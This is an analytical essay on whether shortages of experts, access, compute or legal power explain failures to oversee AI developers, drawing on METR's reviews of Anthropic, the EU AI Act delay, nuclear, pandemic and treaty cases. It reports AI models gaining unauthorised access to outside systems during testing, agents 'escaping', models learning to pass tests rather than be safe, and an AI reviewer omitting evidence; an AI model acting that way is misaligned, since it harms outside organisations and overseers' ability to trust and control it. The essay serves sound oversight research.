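A body that fails to check a developer may lack experts, but it may also lack money, computing power, access or legal authority. These shortages are easy to confuse because in each case nobody examines the model properly. One way to tell them apart is to ask what ten more experts could do if nothing else changed.

Experts could do a lot at the EU AI Office because the legal powers already exist. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can demand information from developers and fine those that give incomplete or misleading answers. If the information is insufficient, the Office can test a model itself, bring in independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. Few other bodies have such powers, and the Office mainly needs people who can use them.

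The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with the companies, which limits how much it would gain from hiring ten more experts. If a company withdrew, the Center's staff would know how to test its models but have no access to them. METR has the same problem, since the roughly $71 million in commitments it raised in six months of 2026 may help it hire but doesn't give it a legal right to enter a company that refuses.

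A lack of computing power limits poorer countries in particular. A university might have excellent researchers and free access to the weights of a Chinese open model, yet lack the chips to run it thousands of times under different conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues see international institutions as lacking both technical capacity and the power to enforce anything. Experts alone would help such an institution report violations better, but it still couldn't stop them.

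Some of the knowledge that auditors need also doesn't exist yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people have begun to talk about "auditing" AI safety before there are solid standards to audit against. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a company's tests may have learned to pass tests rather than to be safe. More auditors wouldn't by themselves solve this, although some of them might do the research that eventually does.

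### Nuclear inspectors and the biological weapons unit

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. A few hundred of the staff are inspectors, who check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of four people, up from three before 2023. The convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for which the IAEA does its inspections, each have roughly 190 members.

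The biological convention's unit is small because governments gave it very little to do. The convention has no inspections, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created an inspectorate. The unit's staff organise meetings and collect members' yearly reports, but they have no mandate to judge whether the reports are true, and hiring another hundred biologists would not change that. Advocates of a well-staffed AI agency could use this contrast to show what happens when governments don't pay for experts, but it better illustrates what happens when governments give an agency a narrow mandate.

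In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Its full extent became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors had much wider powers. The earlier inspectors were competent, but in practice they checked only what Iraq showed them. In 1997 the IAEA approved a new protocol under which states can agree to provide more information and wider access.

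An AI inspectorate could count chips much as the IAEA's inspectors account for uranium, but it would find it harder than the IAEA does to keep its staff's knowledge current. The IAEA has trained inspectors since the 1960s in a technology that changes slowly, whereas an AI tester who leaves the field for two years may return to find that none of the tests they know work on the latest models.

### What METR found at Anthropic

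METR's work at Anthropic is some of the best public evidence of what skilled outsiders can add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in eight claims that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. Three METR researchers assessed this argument in October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version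 also led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A government official who read only the two conclusions would have seen that Anthropic and METR agreed, but the reviewers' reasons matter more for policy. If the risk is low because safeguards work, it may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the models can't yet do much harm, each new model weakens the argument that the risk is low.

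Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. The company kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

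Deeper access led to a more specific disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But they thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A dispute under an international agreement could easily depend on a judgement like this.

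The public, however, could check less of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR published its main conclusions freely, but readers have to trust its judgement about evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. A rival government would be less willing than the public to trust that judgement.

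METR's reviews have influenced what Anthropic publishes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim of very low risk in its February 2026 report. METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in response. It is much less clear whether any review has changed which models Anthropic trains or releases. Anthropic also volunteered for this scrutiny, whereas an agreement would most need to check developers that do not volunteer.

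### Sharing, borrowing and training staff

Sharing assessors between countries is the most obvious way to reduce the number needed. If 20 countries each carried out the 12 assessments in the example, they would need about 65 to 72 assessors between them. One shared team would need three or four. Developers would also have to prepare for one set of tests instead of 20. The EU is moving in this direction. A proposal described by the Council of the EU would centralise oversight of many AI systems built on general-purpose models.

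Every participant has to trust a shared team, which is much easier to achieve among EU members than between the United States and China. Sharing also adds a risk, because if 20 governments rely on one team and it uses a bad test, all 20 will be wrong. Two or three separate teams would therefore be worth the extra cost, and would still need far fewer people than 20 teams.

Pooling also makes the team a better target for spies. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security (METR, 2026). A body that held the secrets of every frontier developer would need much stronger defences, so it would have to hire security experts as well as AI experts.

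Secondments can bring in experts from universities, companies or other governments for a limited time. The EU's new scientific panel works partly this way. It has 60 members on two-year terms, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*, and the AI Office can ask them to evaluate models. But the people with the most relevant experience often come from the companies under review and may hope to return. A regulator can bar them from cases about their former employer, but there are so few frontier developers that this may exclude them from much of the work.

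Higher pay would help, within limits. The British institute has offered senior researchers up to about £145,000 a year, much more than most civil servants earn but well below what a frontier company may pay. The AI Office has attracted some leading people anyway. Transformer notes that its safety unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND. This suggests that some experts will accept lower pay for work that matters to them. Short contracts may deter others, and nationality rules may exclude them. The posts advertised in July are open only to EU citizens, which excludes most of the people who work at American, British and Chinese developers. The Commission could change these terms faster than it could raise salaries to match Silicon Valley's.

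Higher pay alone mostly moves experts around. If Britain and the EU outbid poorer countries, the total number of experts stays the same and the countries with the fewest lose them. Only training adds people, and Zenner estimates that an authority that began in late 2026 would not have its capacity in place before the end of 2028. Governments that expect AI to change very quickly would do better to retrain people who already know part of the job, such as cybersecurity testers, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors.

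### Company testing with outside audits

Companies already employ many of the best experts and own the computers, so governments could leave the testing to them and have outsiders check the results. The White House accord takes this approach. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR's people are too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

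Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison fails on authority, because a bank, unlike an AI company, can't ask its supervisors to leave. METR's reviews have repeatedly criticised the company that gives it access, which is some evidence against the charge of capture. But they don't show how METR would behave if a harsh finding might end that access or delay a model worth billions. A law that guaranteed access would remove the threat of losing it. Evaluators could also come under social pressure as they grow close to a company's staff. Bank regulators rotate their examiners to limit this, and doing the same with evaluators would help, although it takes more staff.

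Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence. This would ease the shortage directly, because academics and rival companies could look for mistakes without anyone hiring them. It would also help to develop the standards that auditors lack. But as Anthropic's redactions show, a company racing against others won't willingly publish what would help them catch up. Gan's finding that immediate publication would slow the whole race suggests that publishing could benefit everyone despite the disadvantage to each company, but only if all the companies did it.

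### AI systems as inspectors

AI can already do part of the reading. In several cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration left Claude models connected to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. A first scan selected 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). At one minute per record, a person working full-time would have needed about 85 years to review them.

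Before that search, Anthropic had used AI agents to look through a smaller set of about 141,000 records, but the agents missed some that belonged in the set. Staff discovered the gap while collecting records for METR's outside review, before METR had read anything. They found a fourth incident in the missing records.

When Redwood Research and METR studied the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the records. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the model repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and was too confident.

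In both cases, a model examined the conduct of models from the same company. Anthropic's risk report also includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of Claude. If a model has a hidden flaw, closely related models may share it and fail to report it. Using a rival company's model would help, though models trained on similar data may also miss the same problems.

People can check some of the AI's work, but random sampling is poor at finding rare events. Suppose inspectors read a random sample of 300 records that an AI has cleared and find nothing wrong. They can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared records contain a violation. If the AI cleared 9 million records, almost 90,000 could still contain one. Inspectors could learn more by secretly planting known violations and counting how many the AI catches, but only if the planted violations resemble real ones, and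 designing them again requires experts.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that AI agents could comply with treaties themselves. States would agree on a treaty text and build their agents to follow instructions except those that would break the treaty. If the treaty banned attacks on power grids, for example, an agent would refuse an order to carry one out. If each side could confirm that the other's agents were built to obey the treaty, it would have less need for intrusive inspections.

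The proposal covers agents that states deploy and leaves those of private companies for later, so it would not directly limit how companies develop frontier models. It also depends on another government being able to verify that an agent follows the treaty, that nobody has altered it since, and that the state has no other agents without the restriction. This is difficult, and Cotra considers the methods for doing it immature.

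AI agents designed to follow a treaty would have to interpret its text. An agent following the 1972 missile treaty would have had to decide how far from the border the "periphery" of the Soviet Union extended, which the two governments never fully settled. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests using the standard international rules for interpreting treaties, or special rules backed by a court or arbitration panel. The panel would need members who understand both treaty law and AI agents, and very few people do.

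## Compliance under pressure

An institute with four assessors can test 12 models a year if developers cooperate, ministers leave the rules alone and nothing goes badly wrong. Pressure upsets these conditions. It includes anything that makes complying harder or leaves less time to decide, and can come from competition, politics or an emergency.

Competitive pressure gives companies and states more to lose by following a rule, even if the rule stays the same. A company that tests a model for two extra months may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state that observes a limit on training may fall behind one that ignores it.

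Political pressure comes from ministers, legislators, lobbyists, foreign governments and others who can change a rule or weaken the body that enforces it. They may postpone or narrow a duty, or leave the regulator without a budget. Companies can then comply fully with what remains, so political pressure may not show up as violations.

Emergencies give governments more work and less time to decide. They also make some promises harder to honor, because a government that owes other countries information or supplies may suddenly want to keep them for itself.

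### What missing experts change

A developer might tell a ministry that a required test would take six months and delay a model that hospitals need. An official with technical staff can ask which part takes so long, whether another developer has done it faster, and whether a shorter test would catch the same danger. An official without technical staff can only believe the company or refuse without evidence, and under political pressure it is easier to believe. Sometimes the company will be right, and a regulator that can't tell and refuses will enforce a bad rule and lose support for the good ones.

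Governments also need experts to distinguish an accident from an attack. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company instead, the Chinese government would have had to decide quickly whether the United States was behind it. If 100 such intrusions consisted of ten attacks and 90 accidents, a forensic team that judged each kind correctly 90% of the time would report 18 attacks, of which nine were real, and 82 accidents, of which 81 were real. The team would therefore be much better at ruling out an attack than at proving one. This would still help, because a government without such a team has to treat all 100 cases as possible attacks.

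The largest difference is in the number of people needed. Suppose three serious incidents happen at once, and each needs ten people for two weeks to establish what happened, contain it and brief other governments. The institute would then need 30 people, while its routine work needs about four. If those four handled the incidents alone, one after another, they would spend five weeks on each and finish the last after 15 weeks instead of two. Three or four new models would go untested in that time.

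Employing 30 people permanently for this would be hard to justify, because the three incidents together amount to only 60 weeks of one person's work. If six incidents a year happened at unrelated times, three would overlap for less than a day a year on average, but AI incidents would probably overlap more often because many organisations use the same few models and one flaw can affect them all. A reserve of trained people with other jobs would be cheaper, provided the institute had arranged their contracts, security clearances and exercises beforehand. Borrowing staff from other countries works only if the emergency does not affect those countries too.

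### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

Studies of company promises offer limited evidence on competitive pressure. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, covering areas such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

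The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored 0%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the commitment to protect model weights hardly applied to them.

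The six highest scores went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These companies were racing hardest, so they should have scored worst if competition were the main cause of the shortfall. All six had signed in the first round, and they probably also had the most safety staff and the closest attention from journalists. Wang and colleagues can't separate these explanations for the scores, or tell whether the promise changed what the companies did.

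Companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to keep the promises they made in Seoul, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Shortly after the summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, announced that most signatories had fallen short, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. The group counted a company as falling short if it missed any part of the promise.

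In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The criteria drew on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field. They were more troubled that the frameworks were vague, which made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell later whether it had kept its word. A company racing its competitors may prefer vague promises, even though experts could write clearer ones.

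Most of the evidence that competition weakens companies' promises comes from how they later change them. In July 2026 a panel of reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, graded the leading developers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first with only a C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. One explanation, from *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), is that rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety, so when one company lowers its standards, the others have a reason to follow. The changes at all four companies fit this account, but the companies were also responding to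 the same change of mood in Washington.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic has explained its change in the most detail. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company was supposed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this policy with a third version that has no such commitment.

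Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth and had done little about safety. Third, some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND considered security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

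Competition is a factor in all of this. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also argued that falling behind would leave it unable to do safety research, and that less careful developers might take the lead.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened this exception, letting the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people nevertheless took the commitment as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

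Williams and Freund still see several problems. A company that has dropped its promise to pause is more likely to release a dangerous model. A pause would also have alarmed others more than a report that admits to high risk while the company carries on. Other developers may drop their own promises without adopting the new transparency measures. Williams and Freund also argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can work, it should press harder for regulation.

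Other critics went further. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

Williams and Freund ended up more favourable than they began. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred that the company admit this openly rather than keep a promise it would have evaded when it mattered. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular risk reports, which METR reviewed later in the year. It also promised to make a real effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at similar cost.

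In the two-state example, a player that restrains itself while the other races gets nothing. Anthropic has in effect moved from promising to restrain itself toward offering to do so if others do, which is a sensible strategy in a coordination problem. But if every company makes the same offer and waits, they all keep racing. The offer becomes useful only when someone else, most likely a government, gets the others to restrain themselves.

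More experts would probably not have saved the commitment. Anthropic employs some of the best testers in the world, and they couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds because the science isn't advanced enough yet. Better science might have helped indirectly, though. Anthropic says its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking governments and competitors to act.

### The delay to the EU's AI Act

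The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or control the safety of a machine. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. Reuters reported on 19 November 2025 that the European Commission had proposed a delay (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025). Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 and the European Parliament endorsed it on 16 June, according to Shumaker's law-firm briefing, *EU AI Act* (2026). The member states' governments adopted it on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun.

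| Rule | Original start | Start after the change |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
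| Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The official explanation is a shortage of capacity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard.

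Critics blamed politics for the changes to the AI Act. *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a senior EU official told the Financial Times in November 2025 that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration over changes to the Act. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had complained about the broad definition of high-risk AI. When the deal came in May, Reuters (2026) reported that critics saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech". The change was also part of a wider campaign to simplify EU law. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council of the EU press release, lists ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals.

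The choice of which deadlines to postpone gives some support to the official explanation. Legislators postponed the duties that depended on the missing standards and authorities. They kept the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, for which companies could already use a code of practice. Those rules matter most to the large American developers, so if American pressure had dictated the result, one would have expected that date to move.

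But legislators also made changes that missing standards don't explain. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, softened the duty to train staff in AI, and moved machinery largely out of the Act and into its own law. National governments also had mixed motives. Zenner, the parliamentary adviser, said in 2025 that member states were investing heavily in AI companies "and you don't want to enforce against that", according to Riley. Lack of capacity and political motives probably both contributed. The standards were missing, so nobody could easily dispute that the deadline was unworkable, and people who disliked the Act for other reasons could make the same argument.

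Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects from the other side that the delay merely bought time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. If she is right, having plenty of experts would only help a regulator enforce an excessive rule more competently. The legislators clearly thought staff mattered, because the new law calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent technical experts. But this request is subject to the normal budget process, so it guarantees no posts.

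### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By then, it already faced its first hard case, because OpenAI and Anthropic models had carried out break-ins during testing that summer.

Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Office's first requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. So the Office had enough expertise to notice that the companies' documents were incomplete, which many national authorities could not have done.

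By 6 December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, a spokesperson said (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations in December or January. Such investigations could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The main obstacle seems to be legal. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Technical experts can explain how an agent escaped, but a court may have to decide whether the escape falls under the Act. Even a willing regulator also moves slowly. The Office took more than two months after gaining its powers to send its requests, and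 two months later it was still reading the replies.

### COVID-19 and the International Health Regulations

No AI emergency has yet tested an international agreement, but COVID-19 tested the International Health Regulations, which are binding and have almost universal membership. They require states to maintain laboratories and disease surveillance, and to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. A government that restricts travel more than the WHO recommends must explain why.

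China had plenty of virologists and had rebuilt its reporting system after the SARS epidemic of 2002–2003. Its laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus by the first days of January 2020, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when one team released it without waiting for official permission. Political control held the information back, and more experts would not have changed that. A state whose AI system escaped would also be tempted to learn more and assign blame before telling its rivals.

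Many governments also failed to comply with the rules on travel. When the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, it advised against restrictions on travel and trade. Dozens of governments imposed them within weeks, and many sent the WHO no explanation. The restrictions were not necessarily bad policy, since some governments had expert advice in favour of closing their borders and some closures probably saved lives.

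States that had scored well on pandemic preparedness often did badly when Covid-19 arrived. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an assessment by outside experts, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both had some of the highest death rates among rich countries in the first year of the pandemic.

Britain's experience closely resembles the staffing example. On 18 February 2020 the government's scientific advisers recorded that Public Health England could trace the contacts of about five new cases a week, and might be able to increase this to 50. On 12 March, with infections far beyond that capacity, the government gave up general contact tracing. Britain had excellent epidemiologists but nowhere near enough trained tracers. In the United States the bottleneck was testing. The national public health agency's test kits were faulty, and university laboratories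 that could make their own tests had to wait for permission until regulators relaxed the rules on 29 February.

Researchers disagree about how much preparedness helped. A comparison of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. A 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health* by Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for population age and unreported deaths, and found that better-prepared countries had fewer excess deaths. The United States still did much worse than its score predicted. The later study makes it hard to dismiss preparedness, but neither study suggests that it is enough on its own.

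The pandemic also showed that countries cannot always rely on their neighbours. In early March 2020, France requisitioned masks and Germany restricted their export, just as Italy was asking for help. A shared team of AI investigators could face the same problem, because each government might want to keep its own experts at home.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

By contrast, the states that in 2025 left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines had the knowledge and the means to comply. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that summer. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012.

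Their reason was the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states argued that the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed every option. Opponents replied that mines have limited military value and injure civilians for decades. The governments had heard this argument from their own experts and from campaigners, but decided that the danger from Russia outweighed it.

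The treaty allows a state to leave after six months' notice, so the five that left broke no rule. Anthropic similarly rewrote its policy before the policy would have required it to pause. Studies that count violations would miss both the withdrawals and the rewrite.

The mine treaty case suggests that an AI agreement that leaves out a major rival will be fragile, even if its members are able to comply. About 160 states stayed in the mine treaty, most of them far from Russia, but an AI agreement would depend on the few states most exposed to a rival's progress. A notice period for withdrawal would give the remaining members some time to react. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every seven months, which is the older rate of progress, it would grow by about 80% during a six-month notice period.

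### How far expertise explains the failures

One way to judge the role of expertise is to ask what would probably have happened if each body had employed all the specialists it wanted.

| Case | Main pressure | Likely effect of enough experts |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to the White House and in Seoul | Competition, in part | Moderate: clearer promises and better checks |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Competition | Small, unless they improved the science of testing |
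| Delay to the AI Act | Politics | Large for the standards, small for the other changes |
| First enforcement of the AI Act | None clearly; the law's scope is in doubt | Small so far |
| China's delay in publishing the genome | Emergency and politics | Almost none |
| British contact tracing | Emergency | Large, if trained beforehand |
| Withdrawals from the mine treaty | Military rivalry | None |

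These are judgements about a handful of well-known cases, so they can't be turned into a percentage. Still, the shortage of experts explains late and overloaded work much better than it explains a decision not to comply. In China, in the Baltic states and at Anthropic, the people who decided were well informed and had strong reasons to put something else ahead of compliance.

The two kinds of failure overlap, because people who want to escape a rule can use a real shortage as an excuse. A test will come in December 2027, when the EU's postponed duties for high-risk uses are due to begin. If the standards and national authorities are ready by then but governments still ask for another delay, it will be much harder to blame a lack of capacity.

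## How a first agreement draws in others

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its competitors were pressing ahead, and Finland left the landmine treaty because it feared Russia, which had never joined. This dependence on what others do can also help an agreement grow, because a government that would never act alone may act once enough others have.

### Momentum, attention and meetings

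Momentum means that each step toward agreement makes the next one more likely. Attention is the time and political priority that leaders, officials and the public give an issue. Leaders can give AI plenty of attention at repeated summits without making the next concession any easier. Momentum can also build with hardly any attention, as when manufacturers adopt a technical standard because their suppliers already use it.

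Agreements build momentum when a later step commits the parties to more or brings in more of them, and would have been unlikely without the earlier step. Meetings can continue without momentum, simply because nobody wants to be the one who cancels them. Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, but the broadest company promises still date from the second, in Seoul. Even when more states do join, it is hard to check whether the earlier step was the reason. A tenth state may sign because the first nine did, or because of the same news that led them to sign.

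### Critical mass

Two works published in 1978 explain how a few early movers can bring in everyone else. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, the economist Thomas Schelling described a critical mass, the number of participants beyond which others join without further persuasion. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

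Suppose ten states are considering an agreement. One will join whatever the others do, a second will join once one other state has, a third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, which will wait for the other nine. Once the first state joins, the second does too, then the third, until all ten are members.

If the second state's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first state still joins, but nobody follows because every other state is waiting for at least two members. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but membership has fallen from ten to one. Anyone who saw only the result would probably conclude that these states didn't want an agreement. For the same reason, the single ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention is weak evidence that states are indifferent to it.

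Any second member would restart the process. If diplomats persuade even the most reluctant state to join early, the agreement has two members, so both states with a threshold of 2 join and the rest follow. Persuading the second member therefore matters far more than persuading the seventh. But diplomats can't observe thresholds, and a government that hopes for concessions has a reason to exaggerate its own.

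A treaty can get around this by letting states make conditional promises. If the treaty imposes no duties until all ten states have ratified it, even the most cautious state has the assurance it was waiting for, because it will be bound only if the other nine are. In the two-state example, a conditional promise removes the outcome in which one state restrains itself alone and gets 0. The states would still need to check that everyone was complying.

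This assumes that states become more willing to join as others do. That is true in a coordination problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma each state does better by staying out, however many others join. Some states may become less willing as membership grows, because an agreement that slows its members leaves more of the market to states outside it.

### When two states hold most of the power

Some states' membership also matters more than others'. Suppose that two of the ten each have 40% of the world's capacity to build frontier models, and the other eight have 2.5% each. Each government now decides whether to join based on the share of capacity inside the agreement. The eight smaller states all join, which brings the total to 20%. If each large state will join only once members hold 40%, the process stops there, leaving 80% of capacity outside the agreement. Once either large state joins,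 the members have 60% and the other large state follows.

The smaller states make a difference only if one of the large ones would join at 20% or less. Leicht's doubts about middle powers amount to a claim that neither the United States nor China would join at that level.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. More than 170 states have ratified, but the treaty is still not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44, including the United States and China. Most nuclear powers stopped explosive tests in the 1990s anyway, so a treaty can coincide with restraint, and perhaps encourage it, without reaching the critical mass it needs to take effect.

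Most countries that have recently joined international AI groups have joined either WAICO, led by China, or Pax Silica, led by the United States. The growth of these groups could bring the two powers together if each worried about the countries joining the other's group. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed in the summer that Washington wanted AI talks because China had just formed partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai. The timing doesn't fit that claim well, since Trump and Xi had agreed to talks in May, two months before the Shanghai conference.

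### Focal points

Parties who all want to agree may still have too many possible agreements to choose from. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate with each other. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better than 11:40 as a time to meet, but each person expects the other to think of it. Such solutions are now called focal points.

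Rules can work in the same way. Schelling pointed out that "no gas" was a limit both sides in the Second World War could recognise without negotiation. A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

AI policy already has a focal point of a sort. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California put the same number into its law on frontier models in September 2025. The EU chose 10<sup>25</sup>. Nobody had shown that danger begins at either number, and any such threshold becomes less meaningful each year as algorithms improve. Legislators seem to have reused the American figure largely because it was round and already familiar.

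OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November 2026. Co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

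Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>N</sub>* to the *N* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>N</sub>*)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

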